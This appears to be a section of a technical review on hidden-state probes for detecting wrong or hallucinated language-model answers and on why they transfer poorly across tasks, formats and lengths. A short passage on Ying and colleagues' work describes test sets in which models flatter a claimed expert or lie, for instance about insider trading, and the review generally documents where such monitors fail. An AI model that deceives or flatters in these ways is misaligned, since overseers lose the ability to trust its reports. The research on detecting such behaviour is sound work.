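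The same experiment tested a probe, a small network that reads the language model's frozen hidden states. With the answer options shown, it predicted correctness better than the baselines. Without the options, good performance also required training small add-on matrices inside the language model, which changes the hidden states. Both cases used the same questions, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. But the probe read the last layer, which ProbeDrift later found to be a poor choice for transfer, and it was trained on a mixture of benchmarks.

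### How the labels change the result

In ProbeDrift, almost every method fails on long answers under transfer. Entity probes by Obeso and colleagues average −0.02 in this setting, even though they were trained partly on long text. For Llama, the best of several methods that need no training reaches only 0.10. Since such different methods all fail, the labels may be unreliable.

The main labels come from AlignScore, a language model trained to judge whether a text is consistent with a reference answer. To check these labels, one author compared pairs of outputs by hand, and the researchers measured how well each automatic score agreed with those preferences, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). AlignScore reached 0.84 on TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum, where GPT-5 acting as a judge reached 0.52. These estimates are very uncertain because each dataset had only 50 pairs,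 and the 95% interval for AlignScore on XSum runs from 0.04 to 0.56. Still, if the labels are close to noise, even a good probe would look unreliable.

Switching to the judge's labels for testing alone, with the probes still trained on AlignScore, raises the long-form transfer scores in the table from between 0.03 and 0.12 to between 0.08 and 0.14. Using them for training as well makes a bigger difference. The researchers tried this for Llama 3.1 8B, with PubMedQA as the only long-form dataset:

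| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

With the judge on both sides, the transfer scores are well above guessing. Longer answers still reduce accuracy, given the corresponding scores of 0.86, 0.72 and 0.55 on SciQ and TriviaQA. The claim that probes transfer to long answers no better than guessing therefore holds for AlignScore labels but not in general.

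In the third row, a probe that predicts the judge's grades well is useless for predicting AlignScore, so the two kinds of label measure different things. One likely reason is that some PubMedQA outputs are a bare yes or no, and these get low AlignScores. A probe trained on AlignScore may partly be learning whether the answer includes an explanation. The judge graded only 5% of the PubMedQA answers as completely wrong and another 17% as partly wrong, so scores based on its grades depend on a fairly small number of bad answers.

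### Layers, pooling and the kind of probe

Some choices that hardly matter with matched training data matter a great deal under transfer. The clearest case is the layer. The figures below are averages over six models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA):

| Layer | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
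| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the first column, the middle-layer probe has little advantage over the last-layer probe, but it scores four times as high when both are trained on another task.

The middle layer is not always the best choice. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's original experiments. On true and false statements built from templates, such as claims about cities or chemical elements, SAPLMA did best in the middle layers. On 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B had written itself, it did best in the late layers, with an AUROC of 0.77 at the last layer and 0.68 at the middle one. The best cut-off between "true" and "false" had also moved. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5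 and 73% with one near 0.9, so a probe can rank new text fairly well and still misclassify much of it.

The choice of pooling has a similar effect to the choice of layer. Across Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 when trained on matched data and 0.25 when trained on another task. Probes that read only the answer's last token scored 0.57 and 0.09, and probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 0.46 and 0.07. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) likewise reports that probes that read only the prompt work best when answers are short and constrained, and that they fall further behind methods that use the answer as its length increases.

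Changing the probe's size made little difference. Results for linear probes depended on how the researchers fitted them. When trained on another task, linear probes scored 0.26 with gradient descent, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.25, but only 0.05 when the researchers solved for the weights in a single step. Probes that used middle-layer hidden states transferred better to another task than those that used attention patterns, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.13.

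These averages include two short-answer datasets, which account for most of the improvement. On PubMedQA alone, with AlignScore labels, the leave-one-out score was negative at every layer tested. No pooling method raised it above 0.01.

### Falling back on the model's own probability

The sequence probability beats the probe on unfamiliar short answers, so one remedy is to use the probe only when the input resembles its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* proposes a simple version of this called Hybrid Back-Off.

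The method starts by measuring how unusual a new example is. It computes the Mahalanobis distance between the example and the training data, which is the distance from their average, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. It then ranks this distance among those of the N training examples. If the new example has rank r, let

R = r/(N + 1)

so that R is near 0 for a typical example and near 1 for a very unusual one. The two uncertainty estimates get the weights

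w_probability = min(R + 0.5, 1)  and  w_probe = 1 − w_probability

and the final score is the weighted sum of the two estimates, after converting each to a rank. At R = 0.1 the sequence probability counts for 60% and the probe for 40%. From R = 0.5 upwards, the method ignores the probe.

On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, combining the probe with the sequence probability scored 0.66 with matched training data, compared with 0.63 for the probe alone and 0.57 for the sequence probability alone. The combination scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting. In the three remaining settings it scored 0.57, the same as the sequence probability alone, so its benefit there came from no longer using the probe.

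That strategy needs a working fallback, and there isn't one for long answers. Under transfer, Hybrid Back-Off scored between −0.01 and 0.03 for Llama and between −0.10 and −0.05 for Gemma. It also lowered the matched score, where the probe was useful, from 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and to 0.03 for Gemma. This happens because the formula drops the probe's contribution entirely when R is above 0.5, which will be true of roughly half the familiar examples. The researchers designed the method for short answers and leave a long-form version to future work.

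### Transfer between answer formats

The study by Srey and colleagues is more relevant to multiple choice because it groups its seven benchmarks by answer format. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA require short written answers, while BoolQ and StrategyQA require yes or no. CommonsenseQA and ARC are multiple choice, and the model replies with an option's label. The study uses about 1,000 answers per benchmark, 80% of them for training.

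They compare 19 features, meaning different summaries of what happens inside the model as it answers, and usually train a linear probe on each. Some features are raw hidden states. Others compress the model's activity into far fewer numbers:

- The lookback ratio records, for each attention head, how much weight goes to the prompt compared with the tokens already written.
- Layer top-m converts the hidden state at every layer into token probabilities and keeps the ten largest.
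- Internal variance consists of just three numbers.

Two of those three numbers describe how much the model's layers disagree. If h̄ₗ is the answer's average hidden state at layer l, and there are L layers plus the input, then

circular variance = 1 − ‖ (1/(L + 1)) · Σ h̄ₗ/‖h̄ₗ‖ ‖

The first number is 0 when the vectors at all layers point the same way and approaches 1 as they cancel out. The second, the covariance determinant, is another measure of the spread of these vectors. The third is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

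The table gives AUROCs. Its first column of scores is an average over five models, and the other two are for Qwen3 8B.

| Feature | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Layer top-m | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
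| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Probes trained on raw hidden states lose little accuracy when moved to another dataset in the same format, but they lose a lot when the format changes. All of these answers are short, so length cannot be the cause of the loss.

Internal variance probably does better because it gives a probe little room to learn something other than correctness. A hidden state in a model of this size has thousands of numbers, and a linear probe has a weight for each but only about 800 training examples. Many sets of weights will separate those examples, and some will rely on the topic, or on whether the model replied "yes", if that happens to correlate with correctness in the training data. A probe on internal variance gets only three numbers, so it can hardly represent a topic. In line with this, larger neural probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

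To transfer well, a compressed feature must also have the same relation to correctness in both formats. A feature that keeps one number per layer, the distance from typical correct training answers, had an AUROC of 0.46 across formats, which is worse than guessing. Even the components of internal variance may not keep the same relation. The covariance determinant alone scored 0.53 on matched data and 0.66 across formats, although the cross-format test is harder. Srey and colleagues attribute this to probes that learn the wrong sign. A probe trained on a single number mostly learns whether a high value indicates a right or wrong answer, and reversing the two turns an AUROC of 0.66 into 0.34. They warn against treating such gains as real. The ranking of features also changed considerably when they repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B.

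The comparison by Srey and colleagues also leaves out a middle-layer hidden state averaged over the answer, which was the most robust choice in ProbeDrift. One of their raw features comes from the last layer, and the others combine all layers. Compressed features beat these raw ones, but might not beat the middle-layer average.

Transfer varies a great deal even among short answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, though probes retrained on each dataset worked. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a Llama model's probes applied to a new dataset kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while those of a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it.

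Srey and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of length. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions and asked for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. The probes generally did worst with the single sentence and partly recovered with the longer reasoning, although the models' accuracy did not fall. So the loss doesn't grow steadily with the number of tokens. A single sentence may add stereotyped wording and little information about whether the answer is right, while a longer explanation adds more of both. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes' performance.

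### Single claims from texts of up to 512 tokens

For the long-form test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 labelled answers pooled from all seven benchmarks. They then asked models to write texts of up to 512 tokens on 500 subjects, including people, artworks, books and cities. One language model split each text into atomic claims, such as the year a film came out, and another labelled each claim true or false. The probes scored the claims without further training.

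The results below are AUROCs for Qwen3 8B. "Energy" is a score computed from the model's raw output values and needs no training.

| Subject | Claims that are true | Last hidden state | Internal variance | Layer top-m | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 67% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 86% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
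| Books | 89% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Cities | 72% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Events | 89% | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Inventions | 87% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Landmarks | 84% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Films | 77% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average without set 1 | | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Compressed features again transfer better than the raw hidden state, and some of the signal survives the move from short answers to long text. It is modest, and it depends on the subject and the model. These are the averages for all three models that Srey and colleagues tested, over the same eight sets of claims:

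| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Layer top-m, trained on benchmarks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Last hidden state, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Entropy, shown in the last row, is one of the three numbers in internal variance. Used alone and without training, it does as well as the trained probe in all three models. The signal that carries over from short benchmarks to long text may therefore be mostly the model's uncertainty about its next token, which can be measured without a probe. Srey and colleagues recommend such probes as a starting point that takes little compute, but note that on Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training often do as well or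 better.

The signal also doesn't depend on the hidden states of the model that wrote the claims. When the smaller Qwen3 4B read claims written by Qwen3 8B, internal variance from the 4B model had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the same feature from the 8B model, so a different model could detect the signal by reading the text.

Training on claims from long texts did not solve the problem either. For Qwen3 8B, a probe trained on 256 labelled claims from the first set of biographies scored 0.78 on other claims from that set, but averaged 0.62 on the other eight sets. Those texts have the same general format, so much of this loss must come from the change of subject or from a change in the labels.

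The labelling model could compare each claim with reference evidence for the first set of biographies, but it had none for the other eight sets. Some sets also contain few claims labelled false. Only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were labelled false, and the standard errors for that set are around 0.05, large enough to account for most of the differences between methods.

### Why one study finds a signal and the other almost none

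On raw hidden states, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Doubling an AUROC and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale where guessing scores 0, which makes it roughly comparable with a PRR. On this scale, the benchmark-trained probes on raw hidden states score between 0.10 and 0.17 on claims from long texts. In ProbeDrift, the SAPLMA probe on Llama scores between 0.08 and 0.14 on long answers when a judge supplies the test labels. Both results are only a little better than guessing. Internal variance and layer top-m score between 0.18 and 0.37 on the same scale, which is the useful signal Srey and colleagues report. The lookback ratio is less reliable, scoring 0.24 on Llama but −0.03 on Gemma.

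The features are one of several differences:

| | ProbeDrift | Srey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a "long" text | 37.5 words on average | Up to 512 tokens |
| What the probe scores | The whole answer | One claim |
| Main labels | AlignScore against a reference text | A language model's true-or-false verdict |
| Features | Mostly hidden states and attention | Mostly compressed summaries |
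| Tasks | Summaries and biomedical questions | Descriptions of people, places and works |

Whether a probe is used to judge single claims or whole texts probably matters more than the total length, since the study with the longer texts found the stronger signal. A claim is a few words long and either true or false, so it is much more like a short benchmark answer than a summary. Judging the quality of a 54-word summary means combining several facts, some right and some wrong, with omissions and style, which a probe trained on one-word answers has not been trained to do.

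The unit being scored, a single claim or a whole text, could also explain why the training-free baselines differ. In ProbeDrift, length-adjusted probabilities and methods that compare several sampled answers score close to 0 on long text, so adjusting for length isn't enough to make these probabilities useful. On single claims, similar measures reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.7. One uncertain date can raise the entropy of a short claim considerably but has little effect on the average over a whole paragraph. No experiment varies the unit while keeping the texts and labels fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

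### Which results come from multiple-choice training

ProbeDrift uses little multiple-choice data. MMLU supplies 200 of the 1,800 training examples in the leave-one-out setting, and 300 of 1,800 when the researchers train on several question sets and test on summaries. The other settings don't use MMLU.

Two multiple-choice benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and ARC, make up about three-tenths of the pooled data behind Srey and colleagues' long-form results. They trained separate internal-variance probes on written answers, yes-or-no answers and multiple choice, but for the long-form test they report only the average of the three probes' predictions. That average had AUROCs of 0.65 for Qwen, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama. Their cross-format benchmark scores also average over every pairing of formats, so they combine transfer from multiple choice to written answers with all the other pairings.

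Few results isolate the effect of training on listed options, and none involve long texts judged as a whole. One is the unsuccessful TriviaQA test by Armstrong and colleagues. Another comes from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which tests an intervention instead of scoring a probe. It derives an adjustment, KAPPA, from multiple-choice versions of a dataset and applies it at every token while the model answers the same dataset's questions in free-form text. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on a set of grade-school math problems.

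## Why the direction for "correct" changes from task to task

A linear probe scores a hidden state by its position along one direction, and the direction that best separates correct from wrong answers can differ between tasks. A probe can therefore fail on a new task even if correct and wrong answers are just as separable in the model's hidden states. Researchers disagree about how much the directions differ and whether they represent truth at all.

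### What a probe keeps when the direction turns

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and that two tasks produced the same four states with different labels:

| Hidden state | Label in task 1 | Label in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | correct | correct |
| (1, −1) | correct | wrong |
| (−1, 1) | wrong | correct |
| (−1, −1) | wrong | wrong |

The first number decides the label in task 1, so a probe with the direction w₁ = (1, 0) makes no mistakes there. In task 2 the second number decides, and the right direction is w₂ = (0, 1). The usual measure of how well two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

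cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Here it is 0. On the states from task 2, w₁ gives one correct answer a score of 1 and the other −1, and it gives the two wrong answers the same pair of scores. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, although each task is perfectly separable on its own.

At other angles, the probe keeps only the part of the signal that lies along its own direction. If correct and wrong answers in task 2 are a distance D apart along w₂, they are D cos θ apart along w₁. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the transfer score is

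AUROC = Φ(D cos θ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For D = 4σ, this gives:

| Cosine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the new task | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A cosine of 0.5 does little damage in this setting, while a slightly negative one puts the AUROC below 0.5.

Real hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, which can make the ordinary cosine between probe directions misleading. Suppose the first number in a hidden state has a standard deviation of 1 and the second, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 0.01. Probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, yet they give almost identical scores, because they differ only in the sign of the weight on the second number, which barely changes.

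Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, and in the last example it is 0.9998. Across pairs of datasets on Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But computing it requires a probe already trained on the second task, so it can explain a transfer failure without being able to forecast one for a task that has no labels.

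### One truth direction or many

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a linear direction. Their probes worked on topics and sentence structures absent from the training data. Other researchers found exceptions. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy on negated statements.

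*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) examined answers that models had written themselves. Its probes generally failed to transfer between question-answering datasets but could work across tasks that required similar skills, which suggests that a model encodes correctness in several ways. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as a name within a sentence, and weaker at the end of the response. A probe that reads only the last token of a long answer may therefore miss part of the signal even if its direction is right.

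In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on answers to seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and arithmetic probes did not transfer to other datasets. When the researchers forced each probe to use as few of the hidden state's numbers as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of those numbers.

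The title overstates the geometry, since "near-orthogonal" in this work means a cosine below 0.5. The cosines also explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost. But the transfer failures don't depend on that measure. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. No weighted sum of the other six directions closed the gap, and neither did a larger network that could choose among 16 small probes.

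Ying and colleagues propose that general and specific directions coexist in the same hidden states. To test this, they built sets of true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional statements concern the meanings of words, such as the number of sides of a triangle.
- Empirical statements concern the world, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical statements assert that one thing follows from another.
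- Fictional statements concern invented worlds, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- Ethical statements describe behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong.

The researchers added two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy set, a model abandons its original answer to an exam question because a user who claims expertise prefers another one. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label a true statement a lie.

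A probe trained on any of the five types of statement worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. When transfer was tested the other way, the probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. Its training data labeled true statements as lies, so it learned a direction that partly tracks truth with the sign reversed.

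A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. This could happen in the four-state example if each state had a third number that was slightly higher for correct answers in both tasks. A probe trained on task 1 would rely mainly on the first number, because it separates the answers more widely. Only training on both tasks would force the probe to use the third.

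Joint training may also succeed by combining unrelated directions into one that looks general. In the original example, which has no shared number, the sum w₁ + w₂ = (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.875 on both tasks. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of their seven separate probes performed about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. In their steering test on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction reduced it.

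The two studies' results on mixed training are compatible. When the training mixture included the test domain, joint training succeeded for Ying and colleagues and came close to the task-specific probes for Azizian and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues saw large losses when they left the test task out. One direction can therefore work for several tasks in the mixture, but it may not work for a task outside it.

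Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the harm by changing the probe's threshold, which leaves its direction, and therefore its ranking of answers, unchanged. Their method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to set how high a score must be before the probe accepts an answer as correct. The target was to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the correct ones. The strictest version met the target by accepting 9% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 24% of the correct ones.

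### The prompt can turn the direction too

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) comes closest to testing a change in format alone. It compares two prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same statements and labels for both. One prompt contained only the statement, for example that Paris is in France. The other asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two prompts were almost orthogonal. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the main change came from asking for a judgement at all.

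These are ordinary cosines, and accuracy fell less uniformly than one would expect from them. Probes for simple facts lost accuracy sharply in certain layers but not in others, and probes for arithmetic usually lost only a little. The losses on simple facts are still a problem for a purely skill-based account, because recalling where Paris is takes the same skill under both prompts. A multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to make a judgement, which it doesn't have to do when it mentions Paris in passing in a paragraph.

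The same experiments help explain the failures on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on positive statements about cities was almost perfect on its own data but had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not". Hidden states in these layers mainly reflect a combination of truth and polarity (whether the sentence is positive or negative), which reverses when the sentence is negated. In the middle layers, a direction that does not depend on polarity becomes dominant, and the probe transfers well. Two earlier studies that appear to disagree about negation may therefore have examined different stages of the same computation.

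Difficulty limits transfer as well. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model can check a list of two by comparing two separate facts, but a longer list requires it to keep a count. The harder statements are also longer, so the experiment can't fully separate difficulty from length. If difficulty is the cause, a probe trained on single facts should do badly on free text whose correctness depends on combining several facts.

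### Do probes read wording instead of truth?

A probe might also fail on new text because it tracked some feature of the wording rather than truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the form of true and false statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the results were by their perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability.

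Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and did worse as perplexity rose. The decline was steepest on MMLU, where each input combined an exam question with one candidate answer. Performance also declined on questions the model normally answered correctly, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause.

Haller and colleagues retrained the probe on every altered version, so a change in direction can't explain the decline. True and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states. Negation was an exception, since retrained non-linear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. This supports the finding by Poulis and colleagues that probes have difficulty with "not" because the direction changes, not because the hidden states lack the information.

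A probe can depend on familiar wording without inferring truth from the wording alone. Garg tested whether wording alone is enough by computing text-only floors, the scores of a classifier that sees only counts of letter and word sequences. Apart from the two sets of number comparisons, the floor was near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. It was also at chance when Garg trained the classifier on positive and negated statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about translations. The published truth probes scored 0.96 to 0.99 on that test, so they must use something that these counts don't capture.

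The result is less favourable for longer text. In another analysis, Garg examined published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a conversation. A classifier that saw only the words reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98, and the probes reached 0.94 to 0.98. The users were role-played, and their messages were written to reveal these attributes, so the hidden states could add little. The wording of an argument or explanation may reveal its quality in the same way.

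### Recall of knowledge

Counting letters and words can't show that a model has learned to associate two names. Suppose a model completing a sentence about Barack Obama's city of birth writes "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where his political career began. With an obscure person, the model may have no such association and just write a plausible city.

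Cheang, Chan and colleagues separated these two kinds of error in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts about people, places and other subjects, and blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. They called a wrong answer an associated error if the blocking changed the next-token probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated error otherwise. The model made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

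They then tested how well several signals could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe was good at detecting a lack of knowledge and much worse at detecting a false association. Popularity alone did almost as well as the probe on unassociated errors, although it describes only the question. The sorting rule creates some of the gap between the two kinds of error, because it selects errors that resemble correct answers in one internal respect. But the subjects' hidden states were also similar in size for associated errors and correct answers, and the rule does not use size directly.

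Cheang and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained the model to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. Afterwards, it declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type, 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The training therefore did not teach it to tell the last two groups apart.

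Hidden states do seem to contain some information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and the probe beat both simpler signals on associated errors. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63. Most of an ordinary probe's success seems to come from detecting whether the model has relevant knowledge, and a smaller part from checking the answer.

This distinction matters most for familiar subjects. Associated errors made up 29% of the model's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with about 1% on those with the fewest. A probe that looks reliable on a mix of questions may therefore miss many of the errors in an answer about a famous person.

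### Statements written for a test and statements a model writes

Most studies of truth directions use statements written by researchers or other models. The false ones are often easy to reject, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio and colleagues made Azaria and Mitchell's statements harder by choosing false versions that were plausible under the tested model. On Llama 2 7B, the best probe's average accuracy fell from about 0.83 on the original statements to 0.74 on the new ones. Training on the new kind of statement raised it to 0.77.

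They then used sentences the model wrote itself. The model answered each TriviaQA question ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The researchers kept only questions for which about half the answers were correct. This gave them true and false sentences about the same facts, such as competing claims about who was married to Guinevere.

Even a probe trained on these sentences reached an average accuracy of only 0.59 on Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 0.50. Training on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements gave similarly poor results, so a mismatch between training and test data is not the only problem. In one set of scores, the probe gave 0.79 to the true claim that Roquefort is made from sheep's milk, but 0.85 to the false claim that it is made from cow's milk. Another true sentence about sheep's milk, with the words in a different order, scored 0.49.

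The recall explanation fits this result. Every question contributed about as many true sentences as false ones, so detecting popular subjects or easy questions didn't help a probe. It had to distinguish between answers to the same question that were all plausible to the model. But Servedio and colleagues chose questions on which the model was inconsistent, so their result is closer to a hard case than to an average over everything a model writes. Gekhman and colleagues' probes beat the model's own probabilities in the same kind of comparison.

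The surface explanation fits less well. Haller and colleagues found that probes had more trouble detecting truth in unusual text, which suggests that a model's own fluent sentences should be among the easiest to probe. Servedio and colleagues found the reverse, even for sentences they built from templates. Those sentences had lower perplexity than the originals, but probes were less accurate on them. The studies changed different things. Haller and colleagues made the same facts look strange, while Servedio and colleagues made false claims look normal. A probe may need both familiar wording and falsehoods that are implausible to the model.

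### What each explanation predicts for free text

These accounts lead to different expectations when a probe trained on listed options has to judge an answer that the model wrote freely:

| Explanation | Expected result on free text | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A single truth direction | The probe keeps most of its accuracy | Mostly negative, including the TriviaQA test by Armstrong and colleagues and the long answers in ProbeDrift |
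| Directions specific to skills | It keeps its accuracy if the text needs the same skill | Supported between short-answer tasks, but changing only the prompt also turns the direction |
| General and specific directions together | It fails alone but succeeds after training on both formats | Supported across types of statement and lying, but not tested on options and long factual answers |
| Familiar surface form | It does badly on unusual wording and well on the model's own text | The first part holds for single statements; the second does not |
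| Recall of knowledge | It catches missing knowledge and overlooks errors about familiar subjects | Supported for short completions, but not tested on long text |

The most encouraging evidence for transfer to free text comes from tests of deception. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on short statements also worked on most of the existing honesty tests they tried. In these tests, a model writes its own responses and has a reason to lie, for instance about insider trading. It has the correct information but writes something else. A factual mistake in a biography is different because the model may have no better answer.

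A better experiment would use the same exam questions in both formats. A researcher would train the probe on lettered answers, remove the options, and apply the probe unchanged to the model's written answers. Both formats would require the same facts and skills, so a large drop in the probe's accuracy would suggest that the format was responsible. Kapoor and colleagues removed the options from MMLU, but they trained a new probe for the written answers instead of transferring the old one. Sorting the errors in the written answers with Cheang and colleagues' method would then test the recall explanation, which predicts that the probe's remaining accuracy comes mostly from questions about subjects the model barely knows.

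## Training probes on long text with labels for each token or claim

Researchers can train probes on long text instead of short answers, but long text is hard to label. One paragraph of a biography may give the right birthplace, the wrong year for a prize and an employer the model made up, so a single label of "correct" or "wrong" describes it poorly. In 2025, two groups labelled individual names, dates and claims, and their probes beat most methods that rely on the model's output. But such labels are expensive, and the probes catch only some kinds of error.

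### Two false claims among twenty

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a probe scores each claim. The scores average 0 for true claims and 1.0 for false ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two averages are then 1.0/0.5 = 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Now suppose the researcher uses only the mean score to distinguish this answer from one whose 20 claims are all true. The two false claims raise the mean by 2 × 1.0/20 = 0.1, and averaging reduces the noise to 0.5/√20 = 0.11. The two answers are then only about 0.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.74, even though the probe separates individual true claims from false ones as well as before.

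With k false claims among n, a shift of δ per false claim and noise of σ, the separation is

kδ / (σ√n)

The separation falls to 0.45 if the answer grows to 80 claims and still has two errors, but rises to 1.8 if the errors grow in proportion, to eight. A mean score can therefore identify an answer that is poor throughout, but it tends to miss a few errors in a long text.

Other ways of pooling give different results in the same example:

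| Score used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each claim's own score, to find false claims | 0.92 |
| Highest of the 20 scores, to find the answer with errors | 0.83 |
| Mean of the 20 scores | 0.74 |
| Score of the last claim only | 0.54 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the false claims fall at random places and that the final hidden state reflects only the final claim. Hidden states can carry information from earlier text, so a last-token probe may do better than this. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, though, probes on the last token of an answer transferred about as well as probes on a token picked at random.

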